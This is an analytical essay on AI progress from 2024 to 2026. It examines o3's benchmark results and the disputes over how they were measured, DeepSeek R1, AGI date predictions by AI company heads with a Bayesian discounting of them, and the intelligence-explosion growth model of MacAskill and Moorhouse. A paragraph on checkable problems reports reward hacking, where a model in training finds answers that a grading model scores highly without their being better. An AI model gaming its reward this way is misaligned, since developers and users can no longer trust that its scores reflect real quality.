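Kannegieter had cited the ARC puzzles against Aschenbrenner. Each puzzle shows a few examples of one grid of colored squares turning into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet designed the test to measure how well a system adapts to new problems. Models' scores had barely risen, from 0 percent for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5 percent for GPT-4o in 2024.

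ARC Prize tested o3 at two levels of computing power that OpenAI chose. At the lower level, o3 made 6 attempts at each puzzle and scored 75.7 percent. At the higher level, it made 1,024 attempts at each and scored 87.5 percent. ARC Prize estimated that the first run cost $26 per puzzle and the second $4,560, based on prices OpenAI later set for a related product. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

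OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75 percent of the benchmark's public training puzzles, which are meant for that purpose. ARC Prize had no version without this training to test, so it could not tell how much of the jump came from practice on similar puzzles. Chollet still called the result a genuine breakthrough and argued that making GPT-4 larger could not have achieved it. He also wrote that o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

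ARC Prize tested the released o3 in April 2025 and published the results in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The model scored 41 percent on the low reasoning setting and 53 percent on medium. On high, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82 percent of those right, but ARC Prize did not count the run, because the model tended to finish the easier puzzles first. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set introduced that March, o3 scored below 3 percent on both low and medium.

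OpenAI confirmed that the o3 model it released was different from the one ARC Prize tested in December. The released model had less computing power for each answer, could handle images and was tuned for use in products, and OpenAI had not trained it directly on the ARC puzzles. In *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate*, the critic Gary Marcus complained that the model sold as OpenAI's best could not readily match the December figure. He was right about the product, but ARC Prize had verified the December score on puzzles that were not public. That score showed what OpenAI could get from a specially prepared model at great expense, which is reasonable evidence for a researcher asking how soon AI might speed up research inside a company. The April scores, which were still well above o1's best of 32 percent, were the better guide to what the public could use.

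### FrontierMath and its funder

The most striking result for anyone interested in research ability was o3's score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems written by mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days. The problems were unpublished, so a model could not have memorized the answers from the web. Earlier models solved about 2 percent of them, and OpenAI announced a score of 25.2 percent for o3.

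OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI, which built it, described the arrangement in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had all the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50, which Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI was still finalizing that set when it wrote the clarification. The two organizations also had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems.

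Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its sponsor, because its contract required OpenAI's permission, which OpenAI had not yet given. OpenAI gave permission shortly before the o3 announcement in December. Epoch AI then made the partnership public, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could see the solutions. By January 21, 2025, Fortune (2025) was calling the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying, and Epoch AI conceded that it should have told them.

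No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But outsiders could not rule it out in December, and OpenAI had run the test without Epoch AI's involvement. OpenAI's chart also showed o3's score in two shades, the darker ending below 10 percent, with no explanation of the difference.

Epoch AI tested the released o3 and published the result on April 18, 2025. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that the score was about 10 percent, well under half the 25 percent OpenAI had announced. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the gap may exist because OpenAI used better supporting software, more computing per problem, or an earlier set of 180 problems where Epoch AI used 290. The two results also came from different versions of o3. Together these differences could explain the whole gap without any misconduct, but they also mean that nobody outside OpenAI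 has reproduced the 25 percent.

Both scores are also uncertain because the test contained errors. Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems in June 2026, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so a model tested in 2024 or 2025 may have lost marks for correct answers. The rise from 2 percent to 10 percent is still evidence of progress in mathematics. A cautious reader should have used the 10 percent figure once it was available, but for the four months before that, OpenAI's figure was the only one.

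### R1 as an outside check

DeepSeek's R1 could show whether the method worked for someone other than OpenAI, though it could not confirm o3's scores. DeepSeek reported 79.8 percent on the AIME, 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond and 49.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and a Codeforces rating of 2,029. These results were close to or above o1's, except on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek ran the tests itself, but it had published the model's weights, so anyone could repeat them. Epoch AI measured 71.7 percent on GPQA Diamond.

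The published method also showed that R1-Zero had reached results similar to o1's without reasoning examples written by people, and without searching through many possible chains of thought with a second model to judge them. Chollet had guessed that o3 relied on both. He may have been right, but OpenAI kept o3's design secret.

R1 would be weaker evidence if DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's model, as OpenAI researchers suspected, according to press reports in January 2025. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages containing AI-generated text. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face who reviewed the paper for the journal *Nature*, could not completely rule out copying. But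 other laboratories had by then tried the method, and their results persuaded him that reinforcement learning alone was probably enough.

The extra training was also cheap. DeepSeek said it cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the underlying model. Anyone planning for an intelligence explosion had to consider that the method would spread quickly, including to companies outside the United States.

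Researchers outside OpenAI later confirmed the value of test-time compute too. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at the chipmaker Nvidia reached the gold-medal level on the 2025 informatics olympiad. The team generated many programs, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted from each in turn, much as OpenAI had done a year earlier. They used a model with public weights, though OpenAI had made that model too.

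### Why the results mattered for an intelligence explosion

Much of the daily work of AI research is coding and mathematics, so an improvement in either is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than an equal improvement in, say, translation. A system that repairs real software might take over some of the research tasks in Davidson's model. That would be the first half of a software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms behind AI and the better AI improves them further. None of the six tests measured whether this help made the next model arrive sooner, which is the second half of the loop.

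The results appeared when progress from pretraining seemed to be slowing. The press article *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning* contrasted o3's score with a year in which new models had improved more slowly than in 2023. Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to check answers, but not people to write out the reasoning, so it eased the shortage of training text that Kannegieter had stressed. OpenAI wrote in September that the limits on scaling the new method "differ substantially" from those on pretraining. Its 2025 paper added that it had trained o3 with much more computing than o1, and o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified. The gains bore out Aschenbrenner's prediction about test-time compute, which made his forecast more credible on the point where he had the least public evidence.

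However, o3 used a lot of test-time compute, about 57 million tokens per puzzle in its more expensive run on ARC-AGI-1. If automated researchers needed to think at anything like that length, the chips available in 2027 would support far fewer of them than Aschenbrenner estimated. Prices for a given level of ability have tended to fall quickly, so this matters more to how an intelligence explosion would start than to whether one could happen.

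### What checkable problems leave out

The main objection is that the method works best where a program can mark the answer, which is not possible in much of research. A researcher has to choose a question worth asking, design an experiment, and judge whether an unexpected result is a discovery or a mistake. On GPQA and the AIME, someone else has already chosen the question and knows the answer. OpenAI's own data provided some evidence of this limit. People preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks.

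DeepSeek explained the difficulty most clearly. No simple rule can determine whether an answer to a task such as writing is good, so a second model has to score it. The model in training then tends to find answers that score higher without being any better, a failure called reward hacking. DeepSeek used this kind of scoring in only the last 400 steps of R1's final round of reinforcement learning, because longer training with it led to more reward hacking. It expected machines to surpass people on any task that a program could reliably check, and left the remaining tasks as an open problem.

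Even a checkable task can be too slow to learn from. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and R1 improved only modestly over the underlying model there. An experiment in AI research may use many chips for days. A result such as "this change made training more efficient" can be checked in principle, but practicing on thousands of such experiments would take a model much more computing than practicing on exam questions. Aschenbrenner had worried about this shortage of computing for experiments.

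The benchmarks turned out to be imperfect measures even of checkable work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently. In 59 percent of them, faulty tests or instructions made success very hard or impossible. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so o3's score understated its ability to some degree. OpenAI also found that models from late 2025 could recite parts of the official solutions, which they must have seen in training and which could inflate their scores. By late 2026 leading models had largely saturated these benchmarks, and OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

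The objection is strongest against the inference from o3's scores that AI would soon do a researcher's whole job. It is weaker against the narrower claim that AI would first take over the programming in AI research, leaving people to choose the questions. How much this would speed up AI research overall depends on how long the remaining human work takes, which exam scores cannot measure. METR's tests came closer, since they gave AI systems longer engineering and research tasks and compared them with human experts.

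## September 2024 to March 2025: what the heads of AI companies said about dates

While o1 and o3 were appearing, the heads of the three leading AI companies publicly predicted when AGI would arrive. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave dates from 2026 to the mid-2030s. They were predicting different things, and some dates were best guesses while others were the earliest or latest that seemed possible. They offered little evidence that outsiders did not already have, so their predictions alone were a weak reason to expect AGI soon.

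### Altman's few thousand days

On September 23, 2024, eleven days after OpenAI announced o1, Altman posted an essay called "The Intelligence Age" on his personal website. He wrote that it was possible "we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*). He added that it might take longer. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had earlier described superintelligence as AI "vastly smarter than humans", so this was a larger claim than a prediction of AGI.

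Altman wrote "a few thousand" days, but VentureBeat converted only one thousand, into about 2.7 years. Counted from the essay's publication, two thousand days end in March 2030, three thousand in December 2032 and four thousand in September 2035, dates that sound less urgent than his phrase.

The 2024 essay's estimate was also close to what OpenAI had said before. In May 2023, Altman and two colleagues wrote that it was conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, or by May 2033. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps a list of such predictions, describes the 2024 essay as giving a shorter estimate, but three thousand days from its publication would end only five months before May 2033.

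Over the next few months Altman sounded more certain about how to reach AGI. In November 2024 he told Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, that "we basically know what to go do". When Tan asked what he was excited about in 2025, Altman answered "AGI", which many viewers took as a prediction.

On January 5, 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* (2025) that OpenAI was now confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He gave no date for AGI there, as VentureBeat (2025) pointed out. His only dated prediction was that in 2025 the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" and change how much companies produce. In an interview Bloomberg published the same day, Altman said that AGI would probably be developed during Donald Trump's term as president, which ends in January 2029.

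Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI employees had been posting teasers and that some fans had concluded the company had already achieved AGI. On January 20, Altman replied that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month, and he told people to cut their expectations "100x". He did not retract anything he had told Bloomberg, since he had never predicted AGI within weeks.

### Amodei's country of geniuses

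Amodei disliked the term AGI, which he found imprecise and burdened with hype. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), wrote about "powerful AI" instead and listed its properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can do anything a person working remotely can do, from joining a video call to ordering materials, and does it better than the most capable people.
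- It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, separately or together.

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei summed up powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. He then set timing aside to focus on what could happen in the five to ten years after it arrived.

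Amodei rejected the idea that such a system would transform the world in days. He thought it might speed up major discoveries in biology tenfold or more, but cells grow at a fixed rate and clinical trials take years. In a footnote, he added that powerful AI would probably help build even more powerful AI. He expected AI to keep getting smarter quickly, but thought this would affect the rest of science less than people might imagine, because other things would hold research back. Readers who accepted his date would still have needed someone like Davidson to explain how an intelligence explosion might unfold.

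At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Amodei told the Wall Street Journal that he did not know whether AI would become better than almost all humans at almost everything in 2027. He said it might take longer, but not "a whole bunch longer". Robotics, and surpassing every human, would come "eventually". Much of this caution was missing from the headlines. The full title of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei claims AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything"* also included "even robotics, within 3 years". ITdaily's *Anthropic CEO* had the subtitle "AI smarter than humans as of 2027".

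Amodei's wording also became firmer. In February, in a statement Anthropic published about the Paris AI summit, he wrote that the country of geniuses would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". In October he had set no latest date. In between, OpenAI announced o3 and Amodei said at Davos that he was more confident than ever, but the Paris statement contains no argument for the 2030 limit.

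On March 6 Anthropic (2025) answered a White House request for advice on AI policy. It wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", again giving an earliest date, but on the first page it stated without qualification that such technology "will be built during this Administration". Anthropic went further when it announced the submission on its website, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this expectation to Amodei's October essay, but he had written only that powerful AI could come that early.

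The milestone had meanwhile become easier to reach. The description written for the White House required powerful AI only to match Nobel Prize winners, and it no longer mentioned millions of copies or superhuman speed. It kept the phrase "country of geniuses", though a single Nobel-level system working at human speed would have met the new criteria.

Amodei made his most checkable prediction four days later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He said AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in a year. Listeners could check the 90 percent figure by September 2025.

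### Hassabis moves forward, then back

Hassabis was usually the most cautious of the three. In autumn 2024 he said AGI was about ten years away. In January 2025 he said on the Big Technology podcast that it was probably three to five years away, or between 2028 and 2030. He also agreed that any announcement of AGI in 2025 would probably be marketing.

People who expected AGI soon often cited this change, since it seemed to show that even the cautious leader now expected AGI sooner. But in March 2025 Hassabis told reporters that the capabilities of AGI would start to appear over the next five to ten years. Lockwood lists him as expecting AGI to start emerging between 2030 and 2035. Hassabis may have changed his mind again, or he may have been speaking loosely each time. In May 2023 he had said that AGI could be a few years away, maybe a decade, a range that includes nearly everything he said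 later. So his January estimate is weak evidence that o3, or anything else he had seen that winter, had lastingly changed his view. A year later Fortune (2026) was still contrasting his caution with the claims of Altman and Amodei.

### Four milestones

OpenAI's traditional definition of AGI, as Time quoted it, is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The company has also used a looser one, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In December 2024 The Information reported a third, from OpenAI's agreement with its investor Microsoft, which defined AGI as systems that could earn at least $100 billion in profit. Altman did not specify in Bloomberg which definition he meant.

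Hassabis defined AGI more strictly, as a system that has all the cognitive abilities people have and uses them consistently. One of his tests was whether a system could have come up with general relativity from what Einstein knew at the time. A system would also have to invent conjectures worth proving, not just prove ones that people had proposed.

| Milestone | What the system must do | Date given |
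|---|---|---|
| AGI (Altman) | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Probably by January 2029 |
| Superintelligence (Altman) | Be vastly smarter than humans | Possibly in a few thousand days, about 2030 to 2035 |
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields, with millions of fast copies | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| AGI (Hassabis) | Have every human cognitive ability, including original discovery | 2028 to 2030, later 2030 to 2035 |

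These milestones could arrive years apart. A system that did the work of an ordinary accountant, programmer or customer-service agent but never produced an original scientific idea would meet much of OpenAI's definition, but not Amodei's or Hassabis's. Another system might make prize-winning discoveries but, like o3, fail at some easy puzzles. Amodei might call that system powerful AI, but Hassabis would not call it AGI.

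The milestones cannot be ranked by difficulty. OpenAI's might require very good robots, because much of the paid work at which a machine would have to outperform people is physical, while Amodei's powerful AI needs no body. If robots prove harder to build than artificial scientists, his milestone could come before OpenAI's, even though it sounds more ambitious. The gap between his dates and Altman's therefore does not show which of them expected faster progress.

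The two men also disagreed about how much AGI would affect society. Altman thought the moment of AGI would "whoosh by with surprisingly little societal impact", in Windows Central's paraphrase. Amodei wrote in his Paris statement that a country of geniuses could bring the largest change to the global labor market in human history. Governments would need years to prepare for the change Amodei described, but might reasonably ignore the event Altman expected.

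### Their earlier predictions

In August 2023, Amodei predicted on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that AI would reach the level of a well-educated person in two or three years. He meant only that a model might seem that way to someone who talked to it for an hour. That put the date between August 2025 and August 2026, so in March 2025 it was too early to judge his forecasting by this prediction.

In 2023 Amodei predicted that AI would converse like a well-educated person in two or three years, a much lower milestone than powerful AI. In January 2025 he gave about the same timeline for AI that was better than almost everyone at almost everything. Because he had raised the target, the similar timelines don't show that his date was simply receding, as a skeptic might think. The change is consistent with him thinking the first target was nearly met.

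Amodei returned to Patel's podcast in 2026 and said the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". This is his own assessment, and a year or two is a large error in a forecast of two or three years.

OpenAI's ten-year estimate from 2023 and Hassabis's range of a few years to a decade also had years left. By early 2025, the three leaders had made many public predictions about AGI since ChatGPT's release, but almost none could yet be checked against results.

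### Why discount what they said

Altman published "The Intelligence Age" while OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion, as TechSpot noted. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, found the essay's timing more interesting than its contents. He wondered whether Altman was reflecting on o1, helping to close the funding round, or preparing for a backlash against a start-up that raised so much. OpenAI announced the $6.6 billion round nine days after the essay. In *Reflections*, Altman wrote that when OpenAI began, it had no idea it would need "such a crazy amount of capital".

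Anthropic was in a similar position. It announced a $3.5 billion funding round three days before it wrote to the White House. In its submission, it asked the government to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, to tighten controls on chip exports to its foreign rivals, and to use AI wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video. All these requests are easier to justify if powerful AI is two years away.

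In his October essay, Amodei explained that he had avoided talking about the benefits of AI partly because companies that do so "can come off like propagandists". He also thought it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a trader's phrase for praising what one already owns.

Even if the leaders believed their predictions, there is reason besides money to doubt them, because people who think AGI is impossible or a century away rarely start companies to build it. Altman wrote that he and his co-founders started OpenAI because they believed AGI was possible, when most people who noticed them thought they had no chance. Investors and employees then chose among such founders, presumably favoring the most confident. The head of an AGI company is therefore likely to be an optimist whatever the evidence shows.

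Vague terms made the predictions safer. If AGI can mean three different things, a prediction about when it will arrive is hard to prove wrong. Amodei called AGI a "marketing term" in January 2025. Later that year Altman called it "not a super-useful term", according to Lockwood, some months after saying he was confident he knew how to build it.

Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves combined several of these complaints in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (August 2025). He used "deep hype" to mean many years of overpromising, sustained by stories that make a technology seem desirable and urgent before it exists. He argued that uncertainty helps sustain the hype because investors can speculate on a future that nobody can disprove. He also argued that deep hype makes companies look like the natural guardians of humanity's future and democratic oversight seem too slow to matter.

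This explains well why people make such predictions and why others want to believe them, but it does not show that the predictions are wrong, since someone who profits from a claim may still be right. The incentives also did not all favor the same claims. Altman's January 20 post dampened excitement about his own company. Anthropic told the White House that if AI systems proved to be a critical danger to national security, the law should require developers like itself to test for that danger.

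Hassabis tended to give later dates than the other two. This is consistent with fundraising leading executives to predict earlier dates, since Google could fund DeepMind out of its profits and he had less need to impress outside investors. But he also had the strictest definition of AGI, which would produce later dates by itself, and three people are too few to separate the two explanations.

### What the leaders knew

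The best reason to listen to the leaders was that they saw models before anyone else did. OpenAI, for example, had o3's results months before it released the model. Its leaders could also watch training runs that the company never announced, which helped them judge whether the next round of improvement was likely.

That advantage is large for a prediction about the next six months but much smaller for one about 2027 or 2030, which depends on several generations of models that no company had yet built. Windows Central reported that Amodei had reached 2026 or 2027 by extending the curves of recent progress, the same method Aschenbrenner used and one open to anyone. When Anthropic announced its White House submission, it supported its date by pointing to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, which customers could already try.

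The leaders' AGI forecasts were untested, but since 2020 their companies had been a better guide to the direction of AI than the average expert. Amodei had helped lead the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and he co-wrote a 2020 paper showing that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. OpenAI bet heavily on that pattern when many academic researchers expected it to break down. Over the following years, progress on standard tests was faster than most forecasters had predicted.

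How much credit they deserve for this is debatable. A person who always predicts fast progress will look wise when progress is fast, and companies that made the same bet and failed are no longer quoted. Still, the bet was specific, and the leaders could explain in advance why they expected it to work. That justifies taking their reasoning about the next few models seriously, though it is weaker evidence about whether those models would amount to AGI.

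### How far a listener should move

A calculation with illustrative numbers can show how much these considerations matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 25 percent chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and a company leader then predicts that it will. The listener needs to estimate how likely the leader was to make this prediction, both if AGI will arrive by then and if it won't.

If AGI really is near, the leader would very probably say so; call it 0.9. But with investors to persuade and a lifelong belief in the technology, the leader would probably say the same thing if AGI were not near; call that 0.7. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives:

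belief after the prediction = (0.25 × 0.9) ÷ (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.7) = 0.225 ÷ 0.75 = 30%

The listener should move from 25 percent to 30 percent. The result depends on the ratio between 0.9 and 0.7, so the leader's confidence makes no difference if the leader would have been just as confident anyway. Most arguments about hype are about the 0.7, the chance that the leader would make the same prediction if AGI were not near. A listener who thought the leader would probably stay silent in that case could replace 0.7 with 0.1, and would then move from 25 percent to 75 percent.

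The calculation changes if the leader reveals a result from an unreleased model. Suppose a company would have such a result with 60 percent probability if AGI is near and 20 percent if it is not. If the listener can be sure the result is real, it raises their probability that AGI is near from 25 percent to 50 percent.

Listeners in 2024 and 2025 could rarely be sure that a reported result was as impressive as it sounded, as the gap between o3's two FrontierMath scores showed. Suppose a company has a 60 percent chance of getting an impressive result if AGI is near and a 20 percent chance if it is not. Suppose also that a company without such a result still reports one 30 percent of the time, by using special test conditions or choosing a generous benchmark. The chance of hearing such a report is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 if AGI is near, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44 if it is not. A listener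 who started with a 25 percent estimate that AGI is near should raise it only to about 35 percent until someone outside the company repeats the test.

| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if AGI is near | Chance if it is not | Belief afterward (from 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction that AGI is near | 0.9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| An unreleased result, certainly real | 0.6 | 0.2 | 50% |
| An unreleased result, possibly inflated | 0.72 | 0.44 | 35% |
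| No prediction that AGI is near | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10% |

By this measure, OpenAI's announcement of o3's scores in December 2024 was better evidence than Altman's statements in January, even allowing for who ran the tests. In *Reflections*, he claimed to know how to build AGI but described no result that readers could evaluate.

Three predictions like the first one in the table would raise a probability of 25 percent to about 41 percent if the leaders had reached them independently. But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were watching the same trends and one another, and they competed for the same engineers, so the probability should be between 30 and 41 percent. A leader who repeats an old prediction adds almost no new evidence.

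The last row of the table shows that a leader's silence can be more informative than a prediction. If nearly every leader would predict AGI soon, one who declines to do so is unusual, and a listener's estimate of the probability should drop from 25 percent to 10 percent. Altman's January 20 post is not an example, because he left his estimate of 2029 in place. Hassabis came closer that March when he returned to a forecast of five to ten years, though this received less attention than his January forecast of three to five years.

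## March 2025: the argument of "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion"

Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* alongside Forethought's launch on March 11, 2025. They argued that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They wanted governments to prepare for the political consequences as well as the danger of losing control of AI. Unlike the company leaders, they set out their reasoning step by step and gave a source for most of their numbers, so readers can check how much of the argument depends on AI companies.

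### How fast AI research effort grows

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure "AI research effort" as the number of human researchers, working remotely, needed to match the contribution of all the AI systems running at a given time. This effort grows because developers learn to run a model of a given ability with less computing power and AI companies buy more chips.

In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. By early 2025 a model that scored better on a broad test of knowledge cost about $0.04, which MacAskill and Moorhouse convert to a roughly tenfold fall each year. They estimate that the computing available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year. If companies used both gains to run more copies of the same model:

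growth in AI research effort = 10 (cheaper to run) × 2.5 (more computing) = 25 times a year

The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year, while AI research effort grows 25-fold, or by 2,400 percent, which is about 600 times faster. This difference matters little while AI does only a small part of research, but a great deal after parity, when AI contributes as much as all human researchers together. If AI effort then grew only fivefold a year, after three years it would equal 125 times the human workforce at parity, while the human workforce would have grown by about 12 percent.

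The tenfold figure is open to question, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with a rule of thumb that running costs fall in proportion to gains in training. But a calculation for language models in their footnote implies that a fourfold gain in training only halves the running cost, which would give about a threefold fall each year. Two weeks later, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that efficiency doubles every six months, or quadruples each year. At that rate, AI research effort would grow 10-fold a year rather than 25-fold. Prices have kept falling at least as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse thought, by 13-fold a year according to Epoch AI in September 2026. None of these corrections undermines their conclusion,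 because their conservative scenario needs only fivefold growth.

### When AI would match human researchers

MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity was likely within two decades and possible well within one, partly because they expected effective training compute to rise by at least as much again as it had between GPT-2 and GPT-4 before power shortages and other limits stopped the growth. Aschenbrenner had made the same inference, but nobody yet knew how much effective compute an AI would need to work as a researcher.

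"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" also cited the scores of reasoning models on GPQA, Codeforces and SWE-bench Verified, along with tests closer to AI research. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems from METR, the best systems matched experts when the time limit was about four hours or less. METR had found that the length of machine-learning tasks AI could generally complete was doubling about every seven months. If that continued, within three to six years AI would be able to do many tasks that take an expert up to a month.

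MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledged that such tests leave out much of a researcher's work, but they called it "fairly likely" that AI would match the best human researchers in the coming years. They were judging from incomplete evidence, and the growth rates alone could not show when this would happen. Their next argument, about what would follow once AI reached that level, does not depend on the date.

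### From research effort to a century of progress

More researchers do not produce proportionally more progress. People working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and discoveries get harder once someone has made the easy ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse used a standard model from growth economics that includes both effects:

(dA/dt) / A = α S^λ A^(−β)

*A* is the level of technology, so the left side is its growth rate. *S* is total research effort and α is a constant. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" takes λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied the period from 1930 to 2015. With λ at 0.75, doubling research effort speeds up progress by about 68 percent. With β at 2.4, doubling the level of technology slows it by about 81 percent unless research effort rises to compensate.

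Technology can grow at a steady rate only if *S*^λ rises as fast as *A*^β. This gives the normal rate of progress:

growth of technology = λ × growth of research effort ÷ β = 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4 = 1.25% a year

To fit a century of such progress into a decade, technology must grow ten times as fast, or 12.5 percent a year. Research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, to reach that speed. It then has to grow by 40 percent a year, because ideas are getting harder to find ten times as quickly:

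total increase needed = 21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 21.5 × 29 ≈ 620 times

Effort that rises gradually has to end somewhat higher, so MacAskill and Moorhouse used a round figure of a 1,000-fold increase over a decade, or about one doubling a year. They compared this with two scenarios for the decade after parity.

| Growth per year after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train the largest models | none | 2× |
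| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5× | 5× |
| Computing available to run models | 2× | 2.5× |
| AI research effort | 5× | 25× |
| Total increase in AI research effort over ten years | about 10 million times | about 100 trillion times |

The conservative scenario supplies about 16,000 times as much research effort as the required 620-fold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculated that it would bring more than 300 years' worth of progress in the decade. Solving their equation gives slightly under 300, which doesn't affect the argument. Elsewhere they describe the conservative increase as ten billion-fold, which contradicts their table, but the table's smaller figure is enough for their conclusion.

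Even the conservative scenario assumes that algorithms become 10,000 times more efficient in ten years. If they stopped improving at parity, additional computing power would still multiply AI research effort by 1,000, about the minimum needed.

Research also takes laboratories, equipment and people to run experiments, so MacAskill and Moorhouse divided research effort into thinking and physical work. They weighted these at 70 and 30 percent, based on labor's share of American research spending. If physical work did not grow at all, thinking would have to jump about 80-fold at first and then grow about 57 percent a year, for a total increase of about 7,400-fold. They assumed 10,000-fold. They added that slow fields such as drug development need not hold back mathematics or computer science, and that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations.

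A footnote credits the economist Phil Trammell with pointing out a more serious problem. Some experiments cannot begin until others have finished, so at some point additional researchers have almost nothing useful to do. If progress depends on the logarithm of research effort, the ten-million-fold increase raises annual progress only from 1.5 percent to 19.6 percent, about 13 times the present rate. This is barely more than the tenfold speed-up the argument requires, and the calculation ignores the growing difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse conceded that on this model "the case no longer seems clear". Their conclusion can therefore hold even if their estimate of the growth in AI research effort is far off, but not if most research has to happen in sequence.

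### The software feedback loop

The aggressive scenario also assumes a software feedback loop. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes this loop from two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more chips. The software loop might run fastest because software could improve without new factories.

Eth and Davidson used a simple example to explain when such a loop would accelerate. In it, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software. The same chips can then run two AI researchers, and four after the next doubling. But each doubling takes more papers than the last, and whether the loop accelerates depends on how many more.

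| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Time | Papers needed if each takes 1.5 times as many | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 months | 2 | 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 months | 3 | 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.1 months |

The number of AI researchers doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two. If it grows by half each time, the doublings would all be over within eight months, provided nothing else intervened. If it triples each time, progress slows down.

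Eth and Davidson summarized this with one number, *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If *r* is 3, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If *r* is 0.7, they take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even in the slower case, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, roughly as fast as AI improves now with the help of more and better chips. A government that stopped all growth in computing once AI could do AI research might therefore gain less time than it expected.

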